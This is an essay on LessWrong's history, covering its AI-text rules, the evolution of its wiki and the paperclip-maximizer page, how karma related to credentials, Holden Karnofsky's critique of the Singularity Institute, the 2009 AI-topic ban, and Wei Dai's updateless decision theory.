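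LessWrong's newest restrictions concern text written by AI. First-time writers may not include any. Under rules announced in 2026, established users must put text that an AI has written or substantially edited in a labelled block, though light editing, code and help with research don't need a label. The team's reason is that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author believes, and an author who has let an AI choose the words may not believe all of them. An automatic detector now rejects posts by established users, as well as those by new users, if they score above a threshold, which the team decided to lower.

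Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the inner workings of AI systems, objected that several of his popular posts began as dictation that an AI had tidied up, and that labelling them would have made readers think they were worthless. Habryka replied that those posts were acceptable, and the detector scored them zero. But he didn't trust authors in general to judge whether they stood behind AI-edited text, and said that many high-karma users had got this wrong. Another moderator feared that AI text would damage the site's culture and wanted the labelled blocks to look more like quotations.

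In July, the EA Forum (2026) began automatically labelling posts according to an AI detector's score, after asking authors to disclose their use of AI had led to needless and misleading disclosures. Its readers can decide how much a label matters, whereas LessWrong rejects posts that score too high on the detector before readers can vote on them.

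## How the wiki fixed a shared vocabulary

Writers on LessWrong assumed that readers knew terms from years of earlier essays. In March 2009 a user called ciphergoth started a wiki of reference pages that users could edit, because the site was "very likely impenetrable to the newcomer". The announcement, *Rationalist wiki, redux*, gave an example sentence made up almost entirely of the site's own vocabulary, including "one-box", "cached thought" and a Japanese phrase about becoming stronger.

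### A glossary with links

Within 15 hours the wiki had more than 20 articles by five authors, and ciphergoth opened a discussion called *What isn't the wiki for?* In ciphergoth's view, the wiki was mainly a glossary, while arguments and new ideas belonged on the blog, where people could vote and reply, and general knowledge belonged on Wikipedia. The user badger suggested a page for every term that someone with some background in mathematics, psychology, economics or philosophy would not recognise, and filed such terms under "Jargon".

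Yudkowsky proposed that blog posts would make the arguments, while each wiki page would define a concept in no more than a screenful and then link to the relevant posts, with a sentence or two about each. Writers would link to the wiki page instead of repeating an explanation or citing an old post. His model was TV Tropes, where short, entertaining pages about storytelling devices lead readers on to more pages. One commenter pointed out that if a post from 2009 links to a wiki page and three better posts on the concept appear in 2010, an editor can add them to the page, where readers of the old post will find them.

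Anna Salamon, another early user, also wanted the wiki to list open problems and the progress on each. ciphergoth doubted that good articles came from lists, and asked how editors would agree on what to include. Salamon answered that a page could list the points most commenters accepted and those that remained controversial. Someone else wanted lists of claims with the arguments for and against them, like those on Talk.Origins, a site about evolution and creationism. badger thought pages on controversies could wait until the wiki had a strong reference section on rationality.

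### No karma for editors

The wiki ran on MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, and was separate from the blog's code. Yudkowsky wanted to combine the wiki and blog accounts and require karma for editing, but he didn't have enough programmers.

Editing the wiki earned no karma. In the comments on *wiki.lesswrong.com is live*, one user suggested that editors describe their additions in a blog comment so that readers could upvote it. Another complained that the wiki was "almost all stubs". One participant observed that commenting was more sociable and earned points, so the wiki would probably suffer from a collective action problem: everyone would benefit from good pages, but nobody had much reason to write them. A page that saved 200 newcomers five minutes each would save them more than 16 hours in total, but its editor would earn no karma for it.

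The same participant pointed to Wikipedia as evidence that people will write reference pages without karma. But Wikipedia has so many readers that it needs only a tiny fraction of them to edit. The LessWrong wiki had "low traction" by 2016, according to its own page *History of Less Wrong*. It still received about two thousand page views a day in 2020, so readership had held up better than editing, and a newcomer could easily find a definition that nobody had reconsidered for years.

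The rebuilt site brought editing closer to the voting system. LessWrong Wiki's *Wiki/Tagging* lists a post by jimrandomh, from about the end of 2020, on attribution and karma for wiki features, and what looks like a small vote score now appears beside each edit. But a later post on the list is a question about which editing features would make people use the wiki more. Habryka gave another reason for the wiki's neglect in a remark quoted in Gwern's *Proposal* for combining forums with wikis. He said LessWrong had never let people make personal wiki pages, mostly because readers would have nowhere to find them, and he doubted that listing them on the author's profile would draw much attention.

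### Summaries of the Sequences

Yudkowsky also wanted the wiki to summarise the Sequences, and he asked for a volunteer to replace links in his old essays with links to wiki pages. He estimated that the job would take two months at ten essays a day, which implies about 600 essays. The wiki came to include lists of article summaries for each year from 2006 to 2010.

Users later used these summaries in a series called "Rerunning the Sequences", which revisited the old essays one at a time. Each instalment gave the essay's title, original date and wiki summary, and invited readers to discuss it in a new thread instead of under the original. The organisers also asked readers to write wiki summaries for upcoming instalments, which gave volunteers a deadline and an audience, both of which ordinary wiki editing lacked.

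The summaries were very short. The two-sentence summary of an essay from 9 February 2009 explained that Overcoming Bias had given too much space to the singularity and would avoid the subject for two months. Someone who read only the summary before joining a thread would know the essay's conclusion but not its argument. When the series reached *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, one reader argued that communities fail if they can't teach new members their customs, and asked what LessWrong would do if 10,000 people joined the next day. Short summaries were one of the few things the site could have offered so many people at once.

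### From wiki pages to tags

In September 2020 the LessWrong team began moving the old wiki into the rebuilt site's tags, labels that group posts by subject. Ruby's *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki* lists 573 pages. The team made 76 of them into new tags, merged 111 with existing tags, and kept 386 as "wiki-only" pages, which users cannot attach to posts. The pages held 266,000 words, or about 460 each, close to the screenful Yudkowsky had recommended.

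Ruby sorted roughly 600 pages by hand, deciding which to merge with tags and which to keep wiki-only, and admitted to making some mistakes. The choice affected how easily readers could find an idea. "Paperclip Maximizer" and "Orthogonality Thesis" (the claim that an AI of any level of intelligence could have any goal) were merged with tags, so a reader of either page could see related posts. "AGI Skepticism" became wiki-only. Ruby kept pages wiki-only for reasons that included overlap with other concepts and lack of importance, and moderators could reverse the decision by changing a checkbox.

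The move also showed definitions to more people. Readers who hover over a link to a tag see the opening paragraph of its page, so they can learn a definition without visiting the page or seeing any qualifications further down.

In early 2025 LessWrong also imported Arbital, a site where Yudkowsky and others had written longer explanations of AI alignment. Its pages were more technical. One reader who already roughly understood the orthogonality thesis said the wiki page alone would not have made sense to them.

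### The paperclip maximizer

The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It isn't hostile to people, but it needs material and eventually turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories. Writers on AI risk use it to argue that a system can be highly intelligent without valuing anything people value.

The idea of a paperclip maximizer is older than LessWrong. Yudkowsky mentioned an intelligence devoted to making infinitely many paperclips on the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003, and Bostrom used the example in a paper he presented at a conference that summer. At a LessWrong user's request, the AI model Claude searched the archives of Extropians and SL4 and found no earlier mention. But Bostrom must have written his paper some time before the conference, so it is unclear who thought of the example first.

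Before the move, the LessWrong Wiki page *Paperclip maximizer* called the paperclip maximizer "the canonical thought experiment" about how a competently designed AI could destroy humanity. It credited Bostrom and presented some disputed forecasts as facts, including that the AI would repeatedly improve its own intelligence until it far exceeded human level. It had no section on objections.

Editors later changed much of this. The edits are visible in Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, the same page on the companion site:

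| Subject | Old wiki | Since April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | "First described by Bostrom (2003)" | "First mentioned by Yudkowsky" on a mailing list |
| What the AI makes | Paperclips | Tiny molecular "squiggles" |
| Goal a safe AI must have | "human values" | "something sufficiently close to human values" |
| Whether human values arise by themselves | They "don't spontaneously emerge" | They "seem unlikely to spontaneously emerge" |

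Raymond Arnold, a member of LessWrong's team, renamed the page and added a historical note. According to the note, many people had misunderstood the example as a failure of outer alignment, in which people give the AI the wrong goal. The intended lesson was about inner alignment, in which the AI ends up with a different goal from the one people tried to give it, and that goal seems arbitrary to them. Arnold first stated this lesson as fact, then attributed it to Yudkowsky with the words "has since stated". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, softened the claims about human values on 5 April 2023.

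The historical note is doubtful. Bostrom's 2003 paper describes well-meaning programmers who make a mistake in designing an AI's goals, which is the outer alignment version. Another user recalled that around 2015, people on LessWrong commonly expected an AI to follow exactly the goal its designers gave it and feared that this goal would be subtly wrong. So the supposed misunderstanding was one of the original meanings, and it was common for years.

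Several users objected to the new name. One argued that the two ideas were different whatever their origin, since a literal paperclip maximizer isn't an example of a squiggle maximizer. Another thought the paperclip story was good for teaching beginners and asked where anyone had argued that squiggles were a likelier outcome. A third called the framing of the edits terrible, because they removed the familiar concept from the record and put existing posts under a different one. For example, a 2017 post about a "Paperclipperer" Halloween costume now comes under squiggle maximizers. Because posts link to a page that can change, an editor can add better sources to an old discussion, but can also change what its terms appear to mean.

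The Arbital import gave the older idea its own page again. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* now defines an agent that values each paperclip in proportion to how long it lasts, so ten paperclips that last 100 seconds each are worth as much to it as one that lasts 1,000 seconds.

### Newcomers who questioned it

Regulars sometimes told people who doubted the thought experiment that the debate was already over. When one person said they disagreed with anyone who still believed in paperclip maximizers, a regular replied that a dangerous AI would understand human goals perfectly well but not pursue them. Another regular said that the community had settled the point more than a decade earlier, and that it came up only when a newcomer imagined LessWrong believed otherwise. The reply linked to a 2013 post rather than the wiki, so users did not always follow Yudkowsky's plan.

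This answer gave the doubter something to read and may have been correct about AI, but it also treated the question as a sign of inexperience. In another exchange, a sceptic asked who would build a paperclip maximizer and how long it would survive. The sceptic also asked which arrangements of matter counted if paperclips were only a metaphor, and whether a cockroach was a paperclip maximizer because it seemed to want to fill the universe with its DNA. Someone replied that of course paperclips were a metaphor and nobody expected a literal paperclip maximizer. Editors and users were still disagreeing about what the metaphor stood for when they later argued about squiggles.

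Skeptical posts on the subject received mixed scores. LessWrong Wiki's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* lists a 2015 post called "Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation" with −5 points and 349 comments, more comments than any other post on the list. A 2024 request for feedback on a critique of the thought experiment scored 3 and drew 9 comments, while the January 2023 post "What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?" scored 31.

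### What edit histories reveal

Edit histories are good evidence of who changed a definition and how it was worded before, and they can also preserve explanations that editors later removed. According to Alignment Forum's *History of Less Wrong*, the explanation for the site's decline in an early version of that page was that Yudkowsky withdrew in 2013, which led many other contributors to leave. Editors replaced this with a gentler account in which people moved on to other projects and their own blogs. The current page does not mention the earlier explanation.

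Edit histories also show how many people controlled a definition. Several editors shaped the paperclip page, while Yudkowsky made eight of the ten latest edits to one of the imported Arbital pages, according to Alignment Forum. Counting edits can mislead, however. One edit by a user called Multicore added 5,076 characters to the paperclip page, but it was the merger with the old wiki, so other people had written most of the text.

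A page's edit history doesn't show who read the page or whether it changed their minds. It also doesn't show whether people learned a term from the wiki or editors merely wrote down what people already said. Two thousand daily views across some 600 pages average only three or four per page, though popular pages must have had far more.

The editors renamed the paperclip page using "squiggle", a word most people weren't using, so the change is a rough test of whether the wiki could replace a popular term. Of the 11 posts listed on the page that were published after 5 April 2023, three have "paperclip" in the title and none has "squiggle". The page still had its new name in April 2026, so the editors kept their term for three years without many writers adopting it, at least in titles. The wiki seems to have been better at recording and spreading popular terms than at replacing them.

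### Did the shared terms help?

The LessWrong team argued in *Latest & Greatest Wiki-Tag Updates* that people solve new problems by building on what a community has already worked out, so they need a wiki where they can store that work and find it again. A dispute over coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, shows how a wiki can help. One user claimed that the wiki page showed Yudkowsky had disavowed the idea. Another quoted the page, which called the idea too complicated for a first attempt at such an AI, and explained that this didn't mean he had abandoned it. They could settle what he had proposed without searching through fifteen years of essays.

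A shared definition is less helpful when one name covers several claims. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses advocates of AI risk work of using the orthogonality thesis in this way. The weak version is that a highly intelligent AI could in theory have almost any goal. A stronger version is that there is a substantial chance of an AI with goals hostile to people. Someone can defend the weak version, which is hard to dispute, and then proceed as if they had established the strong one. The wiki could make this substitution easier by giving the thesis a single name and page, though a page that carefully separated the versions would make it harder. Alignment Forum's *Orthogonality Thesis* has changed slightly in this direction. Its definition used to begin by saying what the thesis "states", and now says what it "asserts".

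Some terms also suggest conclusions. *Danger of suggestive terminology*, for example, objects to calling a trained program an "agent" because the word implies that the program has a will. A newcomer who learns the vocabulary may absorb such assumptions before hearing any argument for them.

The jargon could also cut LessWrong off from people who already knew a subject. In the thread announcing the wiki, a newcomer with a PhD in rhetoric said that members had been struggling to analyse persuasion without knowing the field's standard tools, and offered to point them to some. LessWrong called persuasive techniques the "Dark Arts", and one member had to ask what the newcomer meant. Another user saw the same problem with jargon from elsewhere, and advised against borrowing terms from TV Tropes because outsiders found them incomprehensible.

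The paperclip page supports both views of the wiki. Its editors did correct overconfident claims, which is easier on a shared page than in hundreds of old comments. But until 2023 the page kept the flat assertion that a future AI will destroy us unless it has human values, though many readers would have disputed it. Having a page for a term also didn't guarantee that people agreed on its meaning. *AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* complains that some people use "alignment" to mean making an AI do what its developer or user intends, and others to mean giving it good goals. Gwern's proposal would let users add signed entries below a consensus one, so anyone who looked up a disputed term would also find the dispute.

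## Whether reputation on the site was independent of credentials

The newcomer who offered LessWrong the standard tools of rhetoric had a doctorate in the subject, but the site gave no karma for doctorates. People who call such a site open to anyone may mean that a writer could earn karma without credentials, that credentials gave no advantage, or that karma was worth something elsewhere. An example that supports one claim often has little bearing on the others.

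### Writers without degrees

Yudkowsky has no degree, and his posts were among the most popular on the site. But as its founder, he set many of its topics and helped choose what went on the front page. In an earlier essay, *Is That Your True Rejection?*, he described people who dismissed his views on AI because he had no doctorate, and he expected that if he ever got one, they would say he needed tenure at a major university. Such people had little reason to join a site he ran, so his karma came mostly from readers who didn't mind that he lacked a degree.

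Some readers still wondered about credentials. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a critical LessWrong post, asked what Yudkowsky's qualifications were. The reply was that he had spent a lot of time thinking and writing about AI and had some influential publications. The questioner agreed that nobody could be much better qualified in such a new field, but objected that no other field expects one person to solve its hardest problem.

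Gwern is a better test because he didn't found the site and writes under a pseudonym, so voters could not have checked a degree if he had claimed one. The same was true of Scott Alexander. Luke Muehlhauser used his own name, but he was little known when he joined. One user remembered him earnestly offering to help and Yudkowsky confidently dismissing the offer. By 2012 Muehlhauser's posts, like Yudkowsky's, were among the highest-scoring on the site. So people could earn a lot of karma without credentials, though these cases don't show how many others tried and gave up.

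LessWrong as a whole did have a credential. The About page credited to Yudkowsky said the site was "brought to you by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University", a research centre directed by Nick Bostrom. It added that neither the institute nor the university necessarily endorsed anything on the site. The sponsorship gave no individual any votes, but Oxford's name may have persuaded some visitors to read writers they would have ignored on a personal blog.

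The Oxford institute's opinion also mattered to members. In the comments on *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, a LessWrong post from August 2010, a donor defended the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's nonprofit. The donor had covered more than 3% of its operating costs that year, but might have changed their mind if Bostrom and his colleagues there had publicly opposed it.

### Karnofsky's critique

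Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities and recommends some to donors. People kept asking it to evaluate the Singularity Institute. In June 2010, Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that he did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors to do good, but that he was open to changing his mind (GiveWell, 2010). The following year he interviewed the Institute's staff (Karnofsky, 2011) and debated its ideas at length with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter who had helped create Skype.

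The Institute argued that an AI far more intelligent than people would reshape the world to suit its goals, and that researchers therefore had to work out in advance how to make those goals "Friendly", meaning compatible with what people want. Karnofsky (2012) made three main objections in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted to LessWrong on 11 May.

Karnofsky thought that switching on an AI would carry a more than 90% chance of disaster even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a proof that it was Friendly, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He quoted a LessWrong comment by Wei Dai, who had pointed out that cryptographers often prove a system secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of security.

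Karnofsky also argued that the Institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents. He called software like Google Maps a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would calculate the best action and carry it out. He argued that nearly all software could run as a tool, and that even a very intelligent tool would be much safer than an agent. In his view, the Institute was making catastrophe more likely by preparing to build Friendly agents.

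Finally, the Institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump to general AI. If specialised programs improved gradually instead, they might change the world, or people's understanding of AI, so much that any theory of Friendliness written beforehand would be useless. He thought there was an over 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

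Karnofsky was equally critical of the organisation. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but they had few achievements an outsider would recognise. In 2009 someone stole $118,803 from it, 22% of that year's budget. He advised donors who cared about the cause to set their money aside for other organisations.

Karnofsky also thought that an organisation making such enormous claims should have attracted more impressive endorsements if it argued them well. The Institute's supporters had cited the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he could find no statement in which either man agreed with its specific views. A commenter replied that if prestige were a reliable guide to good charities, nobody would need GiveWell. Another answered that the kind of prestige matters, since an epidemiologist's support for a malaria charity is better evidence than a celebrity's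 photograph with some children.

### How LessWrong received it

In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a user called PhilGoetz said the post had 191 upvotes. At ten points each, these gave Karnofsky 1,910 karma, not counting any downvotes. Muehlhauser, who by then ran the Institute, said that the critique was the most highly voted post in the site's history, and that he would now laugh harder than ever at anyone who called LessWrong a cult that suppressed dissent.

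Yudkowsky's approval makes this result harder to interpret. He upvoted the critique as soon as he saw it, and either he or another editor promoted it to the front page. One commenter pointed out that a true test would be a critique that Yudkowsky and another long-standing member dismissed until other people persuaded them to take it seriously.

Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, generally agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had never answered in clear writing, and he listed recent improvements in its management. Yudkowsky admitted that he had been unable to run the organisation and had known it. But he rejected the argument about tools, because calling a system a tool does not make the mathematics behind it much easier to get right. A systems administrator described how tools turn into agents in everyday work. He writes a program that answers a question,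 and once its answers are reliable, he lets it act on them.

The discussion grew so long that a user proposed, in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a separate discussion post for each objection. By September, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had both published full responses.

Karnofsky had no credentials in AI. He had long stayed out of the technical debate because he assumed others were better qualified, and some of the Institute's supporters had dismissed his objections as a layman's misunderstandings. But his position let him interview the staff and gave the Institute a financial reason to answer him carefully. He offered to read up to 50,000 words of authorised replies, and would probably try to raise money for the Institute if they convinced him.

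Karnofsky also had expert help, and thanked nine people for comments on the draft, including Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic. Ordinary voters had nothing to gain from pleasing GiveWell, and many of them praised the post's courtesy and thoroughness. The post's reception is therefore good evidence that an outsider's standing could get a serious reply, but much weaker evidence that standing could win votes for a poor argument.

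### The critics who came before him

PhilGoetz was impressed by Karnofsky's critique but resented its success. He said he had been making its first objection in posts for years, and its second in comments. Editors had never promoted these, readers had often voted them down, and the Institute had never replied. "Do you have to be outside the community to be taken seriously by it?" he asked. One person suggested that the Institute could not ignore someone so important in charity evaluation. Another thought the points had been public knowledge for years and that Karnofsky had simply combined them into a stronger case. A third asked PhilGoetz for links to his posts.

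Others had made similar arguments. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, the user XiXiDu called the Institute's reasoning a castle in the air, because it built one estimate on another without outside evidence or peer review. Nearly two years before Karnofsky complained about endorsements, XiXiDu also asked why Kurzweil and prominent AI researchers such as Marvin Minsky were not more alarmed. XiXiDu admitted lacking the education to judge the answers.

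A graduate student in pure mathematics, posting as multifoliaterose, published *Existential Risk and Public Relations* the same month. The student had met many intelligent people who had heard of Yudkowsky and did not find him credible, partly because of remarks implying that almost nobody else could do his work. These people then became less willing to think about human extinction at all. The student advised donors to withhold money until the Institute's staff took more care over what they said in public, so the idea of using donations as leverage also predated 2012.

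Both writers kept posting about related subjects, with mixed results:

| Post | Author | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Should humanity give birth to a galactic civilization?" | XiXiDu | 17 August 2010 | −11 |
| "Other Existential Risks" | multifoliaterose | 17 August 2010 | 40 |
| "The Importance of Self-Doubt" | multifoliaterose | 19 August 2010 | 28 |
| "Transparency and Accountability" | multifoliaterose | 21 August 2010 | 20 |
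| "Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure" | multifoliaterose | 1 October 2010 | 50 |
| "What I would like the SIAI to publish" | XiXiDu | 1 November 2010 | 36 |

Five of the six posts have clearly positive scores, so voters did not simply punish people for questioning the Institute. XiXiDu's two scores differ by 47 points, which suggests that the subject or the writing mattered more than the author's name. The highest-scoring post, in which multifoliaterose examined a failure of their own, fits the old users' belief that self-deprecation earned votes. Its 50 points are still only about a quarter of the upvotes Karnofsky received.

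Readers also engaged with these critics. The head of the organisation answered Karnofsky point by point. XiXiDu's first post drew more than 500 comments, including a long reply from Yudkowsky. But Yudkowsky mostly told XiXiDu to read more, starting with his own 2008 debate with Hanson, and asked other users to find the links because he was preparing for a conference. In the same discussion, the donor's defence of the Institute scored 52, while XiXiDu's answers to it scored between −3 and 4.

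Yudkowsky made the contrast worse by calling Karnofsky's critique only the second attempt at informed criticism of the Institute, after Hanson's side of the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate. Several people found this exasperating. One named three other informed critics from LessWrong and neighbouring communities, and called it scurrilous to define "informed" so narrowly that almost nobody qualified. Wei Dai pointed out that Karnofsky had quoted one of Wei Dai's comments. Someone who followed most of the critical discussions thought Yudkowsky read very few of them.

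A critic in the thread complained that the site confined dissent to the discussion area, where few people noticed it. This can't explain what happened to the August 2010 posts, because the discussion area didn't open until late September. Wei Dai had chosen to post criticisms there because he was rarely sure that they were right and the Institute was wrong.

Muehlhauser answered with a list of five popular posts that challenged the Institute or LessWrong. The list shows that dissent could be popular, but three of the five posts were by Karnofsky, Scott Alexander and Muehlhauser himself, who were all well known on the site by 2012.

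PhilGoetz was therefore wrong if he meant that nobody listened to insiders, but right that Karnofsky got a better hearing for arguments others had already made. Some of the difference was probably deserved, because Karnofsky's post was longer, more careful and more complete than the earlier ones. In January 2011 XiXiDu added a note to their 2010 post, admitting that they could now do much better. multifoliaterose wrote in 2014 that theirs had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the Institute. The site may also have had more readers by 2012.

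Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, eventually reached a larger audience. He was one of the nine people who commented on Karnofsky's draft.

### Bad manners and good names

Several users thought that critics who complained about downvotes had usually deserved them. One of these users had received upvotes for comments that criticised cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and doubted that AI would rapidly improve itself. In this user's experience, people who blamed downvotes on their unpopular opinions had more often been downvoted for arguing badly or being rude. But the user had also noticed two comments that were about equally rude and well argued but scored +10 and −7. Voters seemed to forgive rudeness when they agreed with the rest of the comment.

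The AI researcher Richard Loosemore was a difficult case. He said that Yudkowsky had denounced him and banned him from a discussion forum years earlier, and that LessWrong's voters now quickly hid whatever he wrote. One reader upvoted this complaint because it sounded reasonable, then switched to a downvote after reading the discussion beneath it. Another suggested that he return under a pseudonym and present his technical criticism without mentioning his credentials or past treatment. This would have been a good way to test his arguments separately from his qualifications and reputation.

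Something similar had already happened by accident. Loosemore had told LessWrong's readers that Yudkowsky misunderstood an argument about consciousness by the philosopher David Chalmers, and voters pushed Loosemore's comments below the threshold for display. By Loosemore's account, Chalmers then arrived and made the same correction, and his comments stayed visible. Tone may explain the difference. Chalmers was also the best authority on his own argument, so readers had good reason to trust him without being snobbish.

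Standing within LessWrong could matter as much as a title from outside it. During the argument about Karnofsky's critique, Yudkowsky misremembered how a controversial post had disappeared in 2010. One user clearly remembered Yudkowsky announcing that he was banning it but was afraid to correct him. Wei Dai quoted the announcement, and Yudkowsky immediately withdrew his claim. He admitted that he had trouble accepting how much harder his words hit people now that he had status in the community. The rebuilt site later weighted votes so that users with more of this standing could give more points.

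### From posts to jobs

Muehlhauser's career is the clearest example of a rise that began on LessWrong. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, a video for the site's users, he described starting as an intern and spending over 100 hours on the Institute's first strategic plan. The Institute hired him as a researcher in September 2011 and soon made him its director. A commenter marvelled that it had handed power to an untrained intern with essentially no status from past achievements. His posts had made him known to the people who hired him, but they had also seen his work as an intern, so karma alone did not get him the job. In 2015 he left to work for GiveWell, whose co-founder had severely criticised the Institute.

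The Institute apparently rewarded karma directly at least once. One person familiar with its visiting fellows programme said that staff scored participants with an internal points system. By this account, fellows earned points mainly for gaining karma on LessWrong or writing conference papers. They could also earn some by cleaning the house or giving people lifts, but none for improving how the organisation worked. The recollection is unusually specific, but it comes from one person, who offered it in an argument about who should have fixed the Institute's management.

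The Institute also recruited some LessWrong regulars as research associates. One regular declined an invitation, partly because they feared they would feel less free to defend or criticise the organisation. They found it unfortunate that none of the research associates had engaged deeply with Karnofsky's critique. If others felt the same way, the site could have lost some of its best-informed critics when the Institute rewarded the best commenters with a title.

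Yudkowsky's own position did not depend on karma. The Institute paid him $88,610 in 2008, the year before LessWrong opened.

Reputation on LessWrong was worth much less to people outside its circle. Karnofsky listed posting on LessWrong among the activities that distracted the Institute's staff from their main goals, and he wanted to see prestigious awards or successful businesses instead. Yudkowsky told XiXiDu that scientists had no reason to read very long arguments or do much work on peer review, since it would bring them no prestige. Muehlhauser, who was trying to hire researchers capable of original results in decision theory, had received two refusals in three weeks and partly blamed the Institute's past.

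There were exceptions. According to GiveWell (2011), Tallinn told Karnofsky that at a conference in Oxford, Moshe Looks, an AI developer at Google, had advised other developers to listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Looks respected Yudkowsky's ideas, which Yudkowsky had been publishing long before anyone could vote on them.

More recently, people have also joined leading AI companies after posting on LessWrong. Daniel Kokotajlo posted "What 2026 looks like", a year-by-year forecast of AI progress, there in August 2021 and joined OpenAI the next year. He was already a professional researcher on AI risk, so OpenAI might have hired him without the post.

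Examples like these make posting look like a more reliable route to a career than it was, because people remember the writers who got jobs. Karnofsky warned about the same survivorship bias in judging charities, since the familiar ones tend to be successful. To estimate the chance of success, someone would have to follow every user who reached, say, 1,000 points of karma and compare their later careers with those of people with similar education and interests who never posted.

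## What happened to particular AI risk ideas on the site

Survivorship bias distorts the history of ideas. Suppose users posted 1,000 ideas about AI, 100 of them scored high, and one in ten spread regardless of score. Then 10 high-scoring ideas and 90 low-scoring ones would have spread. Someone who looked only at the 10 high-scoring ideas that spread might conclude that votes had made them spread, although the votes had no effect.

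Ideas that failed, or that voters overlooked, are as useful to study as the successes. Old scores need some caution because people still vote on old posts. Wei Dai's "An Alternative Approach to AI Cooperation", from July 2009, had 15 points in one copy of the archive on GreaterWrong and 22 in another. If an idea became famous years later, some of its points may come from that fame.

### The ban on AI in 2009

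When LessWrong opened, its rules barred discussion of artificial general intelligence and the singularity (a predicted point at which AI or other technology transforms the world beyond recognition) until the end of April 2009. According to the About page at the time, this would keep the site from drifting off topic while it was getting established. Users joked about "The Topics that Must Not be Named" and extended the joke to Yudkowsky's employer, the Singularity Institute, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Topic that must not be named*.

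The ban covered the site's first nine weeks and cut short at least one conversation. In a thread where people confessed beliefs that others might find crazy, one user predicted that AI would rely on large-scale induction, statistics and memorization, and that logic and deduction would hardly matter. The user also thought AI had to become an empirical science. Another user thanked them for stating their disagreement but said the subject was off limits until May and the thread should go no further.

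The prediction fairly describes the language models that came to dominate the field about a decade later. The same user also called computer science nearly the worst background for working on AI, which has proved less accurate. Anyone could have returned to the argument in May, so the ban explains only a short delay. If readers ignored the idea for years, they must have had other reasons.

Some users wanted a sister site for AI, running on the same software, whose readers would already know LessWrong's basic material. Another user suggested labels that would let people hide subjects they disliked. The Alignment Forum, which came later, resembled the proposed sister site but restricted who could take part.

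The founder decided on the ban, and votes played no part in it. The ban may have affected who joined in the first weeks, but there was no version of the site without it to compare. Discussion of AI was likely to return anyway, because the founder worked on AI and many early readers came from a blog where he had spent months arguing about it.

The ban seems not to have covered puzzles about how to choose when someone has predicted your choice, a subject close to AI. A user asked whether it did. On 19 March 2009, with six weeks of the ban left, Vladimir Nesov introduced a new puzzle of this kind, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. The puzzle became a test case for LessWrong's best-known theoretical work.

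### Wei Dai's decision theory

In Nesov's puzzle, counterfactual mugging, a very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If the coin lands tails, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after heads. The coin has landed heads, so paying now seems to gain you nothing, yet people who would pay do better on average.

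Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* on 13 August 2009. He asked readers to imagine designing an AI's decision procedure, S, which takes everything the AI remembers and observes, X, and returns a choice, Y. Anything else that runs S on the same X, such as a predictor's simulation of the AI, must also get Y. The AI should therefore think of the world as a program that may run S in several places, and pick the choice that gives the best average outcome for the whole program.

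More exactly, for each possible choice Y, the AI considers every way the programs it cares about could run. It multiplies the value of each outcome, U(E), by the probability of that outcome if S returns Y, P_Y(E), and adds up the results:

expected value of Y = Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

It then picks the choice with the highest total. After seeing heads, the AI still counts what happens after tails, because its choice affects that outcome too. Suppose that it starts with $100 and the predictor is never wrong:

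| Policy after heads | Balance if heads | Balance if tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The predictor doesn't need to be nearly this good. Let p be the chance that it predicts payment when the AI would pay, and q the chance that it predicts payment when the AI would refuse. On average, paying is worth 50 + 5,000p and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000q, so paying is better whenever p is more than one percentage point higher than q.

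People later called this approach updateless decision theory. It is relevant to AI because many copies of a program can run at once, and because one AI might predict another by inspecting its code. In the comments, Dai wondered whether two AIs built by rival designers would cooperate if neither could see the other's code, and admitted being confused about the answer.

GreaterWrong shows the post with 84 points from 62 votes, and 148 comments. Some of those points must come from the heavier votes of the rebuilt site, because every vote used to count for one point. Even so, the post has only about half the 167 points of "The Hero With A Thousand Chances", which Yudkowsky published two weeks earlier.

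The idea spread among specialists despite this modest score. The Singularity Institute's successor linked to the post in its 2014 research guide. *Anthropic decision theory*, an Oxford technical report on reasoning about one's own place in the world, presents its theory as one version of Dai's more general approach. Related work by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reached academic philosophy but met resistance there. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that an act can be irrational even if the people who do it usually end up richer. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* acknowledges that some people still find the conclusions absurd, and its title shows how closely the subject remains tied to the site.

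In *everything-list and the Singularity*, a message to a mailing list he had run since 1998, Dai (2010) gave three reasons for moving most of his online discussion to LessWrong: people could vote on posts and comments, members insisted on clarity and logic, and threads made discussions much easier to follow. One subscriber who looked at the site found Yudkowsky's writing exciting but the discussion mediocre, especially when he paid attention to the points.

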